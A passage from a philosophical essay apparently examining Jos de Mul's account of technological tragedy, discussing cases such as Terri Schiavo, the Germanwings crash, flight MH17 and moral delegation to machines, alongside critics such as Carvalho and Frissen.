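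Without the feeding tube, Schiavo would have died much earlier and nobody would have had to make a decision. Rundle writes in *Between Life and Death* that people have beaten back nature so far that they have created new choices and "a third state of being", neither fully life nor death. Once a patient is in that state, leaving the tube in place is also a decision.

Michael Schiavo's position meets De Mul's conditions fairly well. Both outcomes were terrible, he could not avoid choosing between them, and the law let him ask for either. If he had her feeding tube removed, he would end his wife's life and her family would hold him responsible. If he kept it in, he would, by his own account, betray her wishes. His dispute with her parents also resembles the conflict between Creon and Antigone, since both sides could claim to be doing their duty to the same person. A written statement of her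 wishes might have settled the dispute, but only by having her make the decision in advance.

Schiavo's case doesn't follow the chain that De Mul sets out in his article. The feeding tube had no hidden side effect, and economic competition played no obvious part in the family's dilemma. Technology contributed to the tragic situation by working as intended. The tube kept her alive, as doctors knew it would, and this turned a death that would simply have happened into one that somebody had to choose. This explanation is easier to defend than the chain, because it doesn't require showing that a whole technological system is out of control.

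### Houellebecq's clones

De Mul takes the book's epigraph from a poem in Michel Houellebecq's novel *The Possibility of an Island* (2005) and gives the last part of his final chapter the novel's title. In the novel, the members of a sect have themselves cloned so that they can live on through successive copies. Two thousand years later, their "neohuman" successors live alone in protected compounds, communicate through screens and feel little desire or joy. One of them, Daniel25, eventually leaves his compound, although this means he will die without a successor. In *The Houellebecq Cure*, Vella argues that the sect's programme is meant to end the torment of thinking about death, but that the obsession with death returns to disturb even the neohumans.

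The plot fits De Mul's view that an all-knowing god would have no use for hope. The neohumans have moved closer to that god's position and found little to live for there. Romele quotes a line from the English edition that could apply to them: "Taking God's place turned out to be less simple than we had hoped".

By De Mul's strict conditions, however, the neohumans are mostly victims of fate, since other people chose their way of life long before they existed. The sect's founders are closer to tragic figures because they acted freely, but they could have declined to clone themselves. The novel also can't show that longer lives would make people indifferent, because Houellebecq chose that outcome himself.

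### Handing moral decisions to machines

On information technology, De Mul is mainly interested in what happens when people leave moral decisions to machines. In *Moral Machines*, De Mul (2010) distinguishes three stages of this delegation. In the first, designers build moral values and norms into artefacts. In the second, people delegate moral means to machines, and in the third they delegate the goals as well.

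Speed bumps belong to the first stage. Verbeek (2016), following the French sociologist Bruno Latour, explains that designers delegate to the bump the task of stopping people from driving too fast. He also gives the example of a car that won't start until the driver has fastened the seat belt. Automatic emergency braking would belong to the second stage, because people have decided that cars should not hit pedestrians, and the car's computer calculates when and how hard to brake. A driverless car would reach the third stage if its computer also set the goals, for instance by determining whether the safety of passengers should come before that of pedestrians. If the manufacturer had fixed that priority beforehand, the car would still be at the second stage.

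The boundary between the last two stages depends on how general a goal people set. In 2026 a user may give an AI agent an overall goal, such as repairing software, and let it choose the intermediate goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause this loss. De Mul does not make this comparison, since his article is older than such agents.

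De Mul concludes in *Moral Machines* that delegation need not undermine moral autonomy and may even strengthen it. For example, a man who knows that he makes bad decisions when drunk can, while sober, have an alcohol lock installed, which prevents his car from starting if he has been drinking. The lock limits what he can do when drunk, but it helps him live by his own considered judgement.

This conclusion is compatible with the book's eighth chapter, though it sounds more cheerful than the chapter's title, "Fateful Machines", and its closing part on the "tragic ethics of the cyborg". De Mul's tragic figures have to be free, and people who gain control over their lives also gain decisions they may later feel guilty about. In Dutch, de Mul also puts a question mark after the chapter's title. The main difficulty comes at the third stage. If a machine selects the goals, its users have less freedom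 in choosing them, and a bad result befalls them much as an illness would. Their only remaining free act is the decision to hand over the choice, so any tragic guilt has to attach to that decision.

Such guilt may be hard to assign to anyone. Waelbers argues in *Technological delegation* that delegating tasks to technologies changes people's original aims and often has unintended results, so older models of moral responsibility no longer suffice. Bruijn (2011) goes further in *Geschreven met licht*, an essay written for De Mul's course on the book. She thinks the tragic now lies mainly in anonymous processes driven by capital and technical progress, in which guilt has become collective and people can no longer clearly assign it to anyone. If she is right, modern catastrophes may be as terrible as Greek ones, but no individual can accept the deed as his own, as Oedipus did.

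De Mul thinks that artificial intelligence and artificial life make talk of autonomous technology "increasingly less metaphorical", although he adds that people are still in control for the moment. His conditions for tragedy imply that the more machines run themselves, the less their later actions can count as human tragedy, because no person chooses them. The people who built the machines or put them in charge could still be tragic figures if they had no acceptable alternative.

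### Preventable disasters

Steiner excluded from tragedy any conflict that technical or social means can resolve, which seems to rule out many technological disasters. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the European Union and other countries required airlines to fit cockpit doors that nobody could open from outside. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot of the German airline Germanwings locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing everyone on board. Grossarth and Grunwald quote the accident investigators, who found that the rules had assumed a threat from outside the cockpit. Stricter medical checks might have kept the co-pilot from flying, and a second crew member in the cockpit might have opened the door.

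The crash therefore looks like a failure of regulation, but the lock also poses a problem that better engineering can't remove. Either the person inside the cockpit or someone outside must have final control of the door. A murderous pilot can shut out the crew if control is inside, and a hijacker can force a crew member to open the door if control is outside. Regulators can reduce one danger or the other, and extra staff may reduce both, but no door can eliminate both.

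Whether a disaster was preventable also depends on when people acted. Builders who used asbestos before anyone knew its effects resemble Oedipus, but companies that kept selling it after the evidence was clear do not.

Grossarth and Grunwald avoid the problem by treating tragedy as something people experience, not as an objective property of an event. They call a consequence tragic when people expected a technology to greatly improve their lives and then find that it has at least partly done the opposite. This covers direct reversals, as when a technology meant to relieve hunger makes it worse. It also covers a slow loss of the freedom to shape one's life within a "techno-economical system", which is close to De Mul's concern. Their approach explains why people would call the Germanwings crash tragic even though better rules might have prevented it. But it also counts a simple design fault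 as tragic whenever the public had high hopes, which De Mul's stricter conditions rule out.

De Mul argues that people can prevent particular technological tragedies but can never "fully" avoid such tragedies. In the foreword, he discusses Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was carrying 298 people when a missile brought it down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. Writing soon afterwards, he thought that pro-Russian separatists had probably mistaken it for a military aircraft. He calls this a tragedy in the classical sense, but notes that other airlines had been avoiding the area.

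De Mul is almost certainly right that disasters will continue, but this doesn't make any of them tragic in his strict sense. It may be inevitable that some aircraft will crash, even though people could have prevented each crash that occurs.

De Mul could reply that the tragic choice belongs to a whole society. A society that chooses to have air travel knows that some passengers will die, although it doesn't know which. But it could fly much less, or avoid war zones, so this is closer to an accepted risk than to a trap. The reply works better for synthetic fertiliser, which billions of people now need in order to eat but which damages soil and water. A society must choose between catastrophe if it stops using fertiliser and continuing harm if it doesn't. Better engineering can reduce the harm but has not yet removed the choice.

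## Recognising tragedy and acting without full control

A society can depend on synthetic fertiliser for generations without seeing its situation as tragic. De Mul's claim that tragedy is being reborn therefore holds only if people recognise tragic events as tragic, and scholars disagree about whether modern culture allows this.

### Has the tragic become universal?

George Steiner thought modern people had lost their awareness of the tragic along with the art form. His critics reply that the tragic has spread to everyone. De Mul draws on several of these critics, many from a 2004 issue of *New Literary History*. They say Steiner treats Greek tragedy as a fixed model, although writers have kept reinventing the genre, and they accuse him of an elitist preference for high-ranking male heroes. In the same issue, Steiner still defended an "aristocracy of suffering". De Mul agrees with the critics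 about the history, since women, strangers and the community play crucial parts in many Greek plays.

Raymond Williams begins *Modern Tragedy* by observing that everyone meets tragic events in life. In *Sweet Violence*, Terry Eagleton explains that such events have become more common because more people are free to make their own choices, and tragedy happens where freedom collides with fate. Rita Felski, who introduced the journal issue, speaks of a universalisation of the tragic, and many of her contributors look for it in popular culture.

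De Mul accepts that tragic events have probably multiplied but denies that tragic awareness has grown with them. This is a good reply to Williams and Eagleton, who are talking about what happens to people. It is a weaker reply to Felski, because De Mul defines tragedy as the art form that expresses tragic awareness, and if popular films express that awareness, somebody must have it. His best answer would be that scattered films and novels don't amount to a shared outlook like the one he finds in Athens.

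De Mul gives the American invasion of Iraq as an example of a culture that is tragic without knowing it. The invasion was supposed to bring instant democracy through a display of technological superiority. According to De Mul, many European observers saw the disaster coming from the start, while the people responsible understood it only afterwards. The example fits his looser definition of tragedy but not the strict one, because the American government could have stayed out of Iraq. The European observers also didn't necessarily have the tragic awareness that the Americans lacked, since someone who predicts that a war will fail because of bad planning is making a technical criticism.

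De Mul suggests that tragic awareness is now returning, and that postmodernity could be defined as its rebirth within modern culture. He gave examples in an Erasmus Magazine interview, *Technology is helping us stave off fate* (2018), after a year of scandals about Facebook and privacy. He said people were increasingly realising that "we've created something we are barely able to control any longer". But he also thought Westerners were still susceptible to the utopian belief in technology, and pointed to apps whose only function is to keep people away from their other apps. Anger at Facebook is weak evidence of tragic awareness, because much of it was directed at companies that misused data for profit, and anyone who hopes a stricter privacy law will stop them still believes the problem can be solved.

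### Carvalho's objection

The Portuguese philosopher Carvalho (2025), in *Taming the Tragic*, accepts that technology causes tragic events but argues that modern people can hardly recognise them as tragic. He cites De Mul's book for the observation that the tragic has reappeared in a culture that seemed to have banished it. He says he disagrees with some of De Mul's conclusions without specifying which, but he most likely means the claim that tragic awareness has been reborn.

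Carvalho starts from *hamartia*, Aristotle's word for the mistake that ruins a tragic hero. He takes it to mean ignorance of some relevant fact, not a moral failing, so the hero causes the catastrophe without intending it. In his view, people who use modern technology are always in this position, because they can't see the consequences of their everyday actions. But Oedipus eventually discovers what he has done, and the audience feels terror and pity. Carvalho thinks users of technology rarely make such a discovery.

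He explains this partly through the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. A person who injures a neighbour sees the injury and feels remorse, but someone who does one small job in a large organisation may contribute to thousands of deaths without ever seeing a victim, and nobody can feel a thousand times the remorse. Anders had Auschwitz and Hiroshima in mind, and Carvalho adds climate change, which people may know they are helping to cause without feeling responsible. Anders wanted people to close the gap by deliberately stretching their imagination, but Carvalho doubts that this can work.

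Carvalho's other explanation is faith in progress, which has replaced the Christian hope of compensation. Modern people therefore treat each disaster as a fault in planning, knowledge or institutions that somebody can repair. Victims may receive money, and engineers learn from their misfortune how to protect others. From a tragic point of view, however, the loss is final and no later improvement makes up for it.

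Dutch politics offers some support for this account. A report on how governments handle risk, *nieuwe perspectieven bij het omgaan met risicos en verantwoordelijkheden* (2012), describes a spiral in which an incident leads to calls for measures to rule out the risk. A government that quickly agrees strengthens the impression that it is society's main safety net. When something goes wrong again, people are disappointed in the government, which then takes further and sometimes disproportionate measures. According to van Eeten, in *Het taboe op fatalisme*, scholars of public administration have spent decades trying to abandon the idea that collective intervention can cure every social ill, but politicians have taken little notice. Yet one Dutch name for the pattern is *pech moet weg*, "bad luck must go". People who use this phrase critically have evidently noticed that bad luck can't be eliminated,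 so the awareness Carvalho finds lacking is not entirely absent.

Carvalho also argues that technology makes the tragic harder to recognise by turning necessity into choice. Until the 1980s, he writes, parents learned at birth whether their child had an ailment. With prenatal diagnosis they can find out earlier and decide whether to end the pregnancy, so a condition parents once had to endure becomes a problem they can solve. But parents who receive a bad result may not feel they have solved anything. They may dread both outcomes, as Michael Schiavo presumably did, and they can no longer avoid choosing. Eagleton's view that greater freedom makes tragedy more likely fits this case better than Carvalho's. It is also hard to believe that parents in this position never recognise it as tragic, whatever the people around them believe about progress.

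### What evidence would settle the dispute

Both philosophers could explain away almost any evidence. De Mul can call it tragic blindness when people fail to see a disaster as tragic, and Carvalho can say that people who weep over it are consuming the news as entertainment.

De Mul and Carvalho also expect different things of awareness. De Mul asks only for recognition, which people can have without expressing it. Carvalho wants people to feel terror and pity, to see themselves as the source of the catastrophe, and to belong to a community that shares this outlook. Many individuals could therefore have the awareness De Mul describes even if no modern society has the kind Carvalho looks for.

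A fair test would concentrate on disasters in which the people responsible had no acceptable alternative, since people who call an avoidable accident avoidable aren't being blind to tragedy. Researchers could interview the engineers, doctors and officials who made the decisions, and compare their answers with similar testimony from earlier decades. It would support De Mul if more of them now say that they caused the harm, could not have avoided causing some harm, and don't expect any reform to make up for it. If nearly all of them name a fault that somebody should have repaired, Carvalho is probably right. Official inquiries would be less useful, because investigators are paid to look for faults.

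Nobody seems to have done such a study, and the existing observations conflict. Grossarth and Grunwald note that public debate after the Germanwings crash focused on who was responsible and hardly mentioned the tragic side of a safety lock that made the crash possible. They think discussion of tragedy is declining because digital media push people towards fixed positions, for instance on nuclear energy. But their companion article, *The Weightlessness of Flying* (2025), says that people repeatedly describe new technologies in tragic terms. They give no figures for either trend.

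### Prudence and affirmation after flight MH17

People have to make decisions about technology whether or not they see anything tragic in it, and De Mul thinks they do so without full control. In his 2014 foreword, he warns readers not to expect a simple way to prevent technological tragedies. He describes two attitudes and declines to choose between them.

The first attitude is prudence, which De Mul takes from Aristotle. A prudent person judges what to do in particular circumstances, without a rule that settles every case in advance. For De Mul, the aim is to cause no more tragedies than are unavoidable. The second attitude is Nietzsche's aesthetic affirmation, in which people accept the tragic side of life by giving it a form they can bear to look at. De Mul says both attitudes offer some consolation.

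De Mul illustrates these responses with the shooting down of flight MH17. The prudent response is to treat the disaster as a cruel lesson and avoid the risks that led to it. For example, an airline can stop flying over a war zone, and a government can close its airspace sooner. De Mul asks whether Ukraine was guilty of hubris when it declared the airspace safe. The aesthetic response was the ceremony at Eindhoven airport, where the Dutch received the remains of the passengers. De Mul calls the ceremony a "sublime" attempt to give form to an unbearable fate.

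The two responses are compatible because safety rules can protect future passengers while a ceremony honours the dead, and neither does both. But they can still interfere with each other. A government could use a moving ceremony to distract people from its mistakes, or an inquiry could leave relatives with recommendations but no public recognition of their loss.

Affirmation is also easier to defend when people affirm their own fate. Oedipus can accept his suffering as part of his life, but a head of state can't accept a passenger's death on behalf of her parents. This objection is weaker if the Eindhoven ceremony was meant for mourning with the relatives, but then "affirmation" seems too strong a word.

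De Mul extends the guilt for MH17 beyond the separatists he thought responsible to Ukraine, Malaysia Airlines and the eastward expansion of NATO. He insists that nothing can justify shooting down an airliner, but a long list of contributors can make the people who fired the missile seem less responsible than they were. A tragic reading needs to distinguish someone who made a mistake about airspace from someone who launched a missile without knowing what it would hit.

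De Mul's idea of prudence also has a gap, because people can avoid unnecessary tragedies only if they can tell which ones are unnecessary, and they often learn this afterwards or never. He points out that Dutch road traffic still kills about twice as many people each year as died on MH17. A country that applied prudence by comparing death tolls might therefore put more effort into road safety than into preventing rare air disasters, though De Mul doesn't draw this practical conclusion.

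### Art and pity

Nietzsche had hoped that art would bring tragic culture back. De Mul no longer expects art to save anyone, but he thinks it can describe life with technology without optimism or pessimism, and make people feel more at home among their "promethean prostheses". It might also make them a little less blind about what they hope technology will do. None of this, he adds, will prevent technologies from failing or people from suffering.

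Carvalho doubts that art can do even this much. He argues that Greek playwrights shared myths and expectations with their audiences, while a modern theatregoer is one consumer among many. He concludes that even a good tragedy about climate change would not seem tragic to its audience, because they would not believe that anything is final. This goes too far, because people watching a play about a dead child don't need shared myths to understand that the child will not come back. Carvalho is more convincing about scale, since a play can show one family's loss much more easily than the combined effect of millions of car journeys.

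De Mul wants art to cherish pity above all. He calls it Prometheus's most precious gift to humans and says it distinguishes them from the gods. *Prometheus Bound* hardly supports that distinction, since Prometheus is a god who pities mortals, and the sea goddesses of the chorus pity him. But De Mul doesn't need the contrast to recommend pity. Pity is a suitable response to people who have caused harm they could not have avoided, because an observer can pity them without pretending they did nothing.

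### Frissen's restrained state and De Mul's welfare state

Pity doesn't determine what a government should do, and two Dutch writers have drawn opposite political conclusions from tragedy. Paul Frissen, a scholar of public administration, published *De fatale staat* ("The Fatal State") in 2013, seven years after De Mul's book. According to the bookseller Hoeksteen Boekhandel, Frissen objects to politics that seeks a solution for everything from obesity and bullying to climate change. In his view, trying to banish all bad luck produces a state that intervenes everywhere. He thinks a plural society has to accept that life is imperfect and full of contradictions, so doing nothing is always an option and a degree of fatalism in the state is good for freedom. In *Het publieke domein is van de burger*, Frissen (2013) also asked whether politicians dared to return the public domain to citizens without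 prescribing what sort of citizens they should be.

De Mul replies in his foreword that Frissen's view fits the neoliberal call for a smaller state, whether or not Frissen intends it to. De Mul thinks the tradition of tragedy, from the Greek plays to the modern European novel and film, has made Europeans sensitive to how fate can strike anyone. This sensitivity, he thinks, led to the idea of solidarity and its practice in the welfare state.

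Neither conclusion follows from tragedy alone. Governments can reduce illness even though they can't abolish it, so Frissen needs a separate argument about freedom or the harm that intervention does. De Mul's example of the burning house also undermines the slogan that doing nothing is always an option, because staying outside is a fatal choice too. Likewise, a state that stays out of a problem is responsible for that choice.

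De Mul needs an argument for public insurance in particular. If anyone can fall ill, everyone has a reason to share the cost, but a church, a family or a private insurer could organise this too. His historical claim is also bold, because Christian charity and the labour movement are obvious rival explanations for the welfare state, and he doesn't rule them out in the foreword.

Frissen and De Mul may disagree less than they seem to, because preventing misfortune and helping its victims are different tasks. A government that bans every risky activity is trying to abolish fate, whereas one that pays a disability benefit accepts that some people will become disabled and shares the cost. Someone could therefore agree with Frissen about excessive safety rules and with De Mul about social insurance. Carvalho might object that paying victims is another way of denying that their loss is final, but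 a government can help someone who has lost a leg pay the rent without implying that the money makes up for the loss.

### The charge of fatalism

Fatalists believe that what people do makes no difference to what happens. De Mul can't be a fatalist in this sense, because his tragic figures have to act freely. But someone who hears often enough that technology escapes human control may still give up trying to influence it.

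Schlaudt and Anonymous (2025), in *The History of Technology as Experiment and Tragedy*, raise this worry about tragic thinking in general. Their editorial compares two views of technological history. On the experimental view, a society introduces a technology, observes what happens and corrects its course. Chauncey Starr took this approach in a 1969 article, treating the history of technology as an experiment that reveals which risks a society will accept for which benefits. On the tragic view, people understand the danger only through the catastrophe, when they can no longer undo the damage.

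In their editorial, Schlaudt and his anonymous co-editor criticise both the experimental and the tragic view. An experimenter can callously treat victims' deaths as data and overlook irreversible damage. A tragic observer sees the victims and the loss but has no advice and may become politically paralysed. The editors therefore want to keep the two views side by side. They think each new technology might offer a chance to do better, for instance by deciding against using it as a weapon.

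The editorial doesn't discuss De Mul, and its criticism applies to only part of his position. His notion of prudence already includes the experimental idea that people should learn from disasters. He is more fatalistic about technology as a whole. He thinks that nobody can stop it and that those who oppose it suffer for it. He ends his English article with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that people play with fire because "the alternative is cowardice in the face of the unknown". That is poor advice about a technology whose dangers are already known, because refusing to use it can be prudent rather than cowardly.

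Grossarth and Grunwald make a more practical proposal. They work on technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely consequences to help those who must decide about it. When the field began in the 1970s, its practitioners hoped for full knowledge and control. They later allowed for uncertainty and public participation, but rarely spoke of tragedy. Grossarth and Grunwald suggest adding interviews, memories and stories to the usual methods, partly to keep expectations of control realistic. Their 2026 article doesn't list De Mul in its references, although their concern with misplaced hopes of control is close to his.

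Their companion article gives an example of what such stories could add. If a city installs surveillance cameras to reduce crime, crime figures may show whether the cameras work, but someone has to ask innocent people whether they have begun to avoid the city centre because they feel watched. The answers also need checking, since Grossarth and Grunwald warn that people sometimes blame technology for problems with other causes. For example, a worker may say that robots are taking jobs, when in fact managers have decided to replace the staff.

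De Mul offers less help with a particular decision. Air conditioning, for example, protects people from the heat but adds to the warming that makes them need it. According to Grossarth and Grunwald, it accounts for about 7 per cent of the world's electricity use and 3 to 4 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. A town deciding whether to install it in a nursing home could learn from De Mul that refusing is also a choice with victims, and that somebody should take responsibility for the harm either way. But the town would also need to know how many residents the heat endangers, whether shade and insulation would protect them, and where the electricity comes from. De Mul's theory can't supply those facts, and it gives no way to weigh the residents' lives against the harm to people elsewhere.
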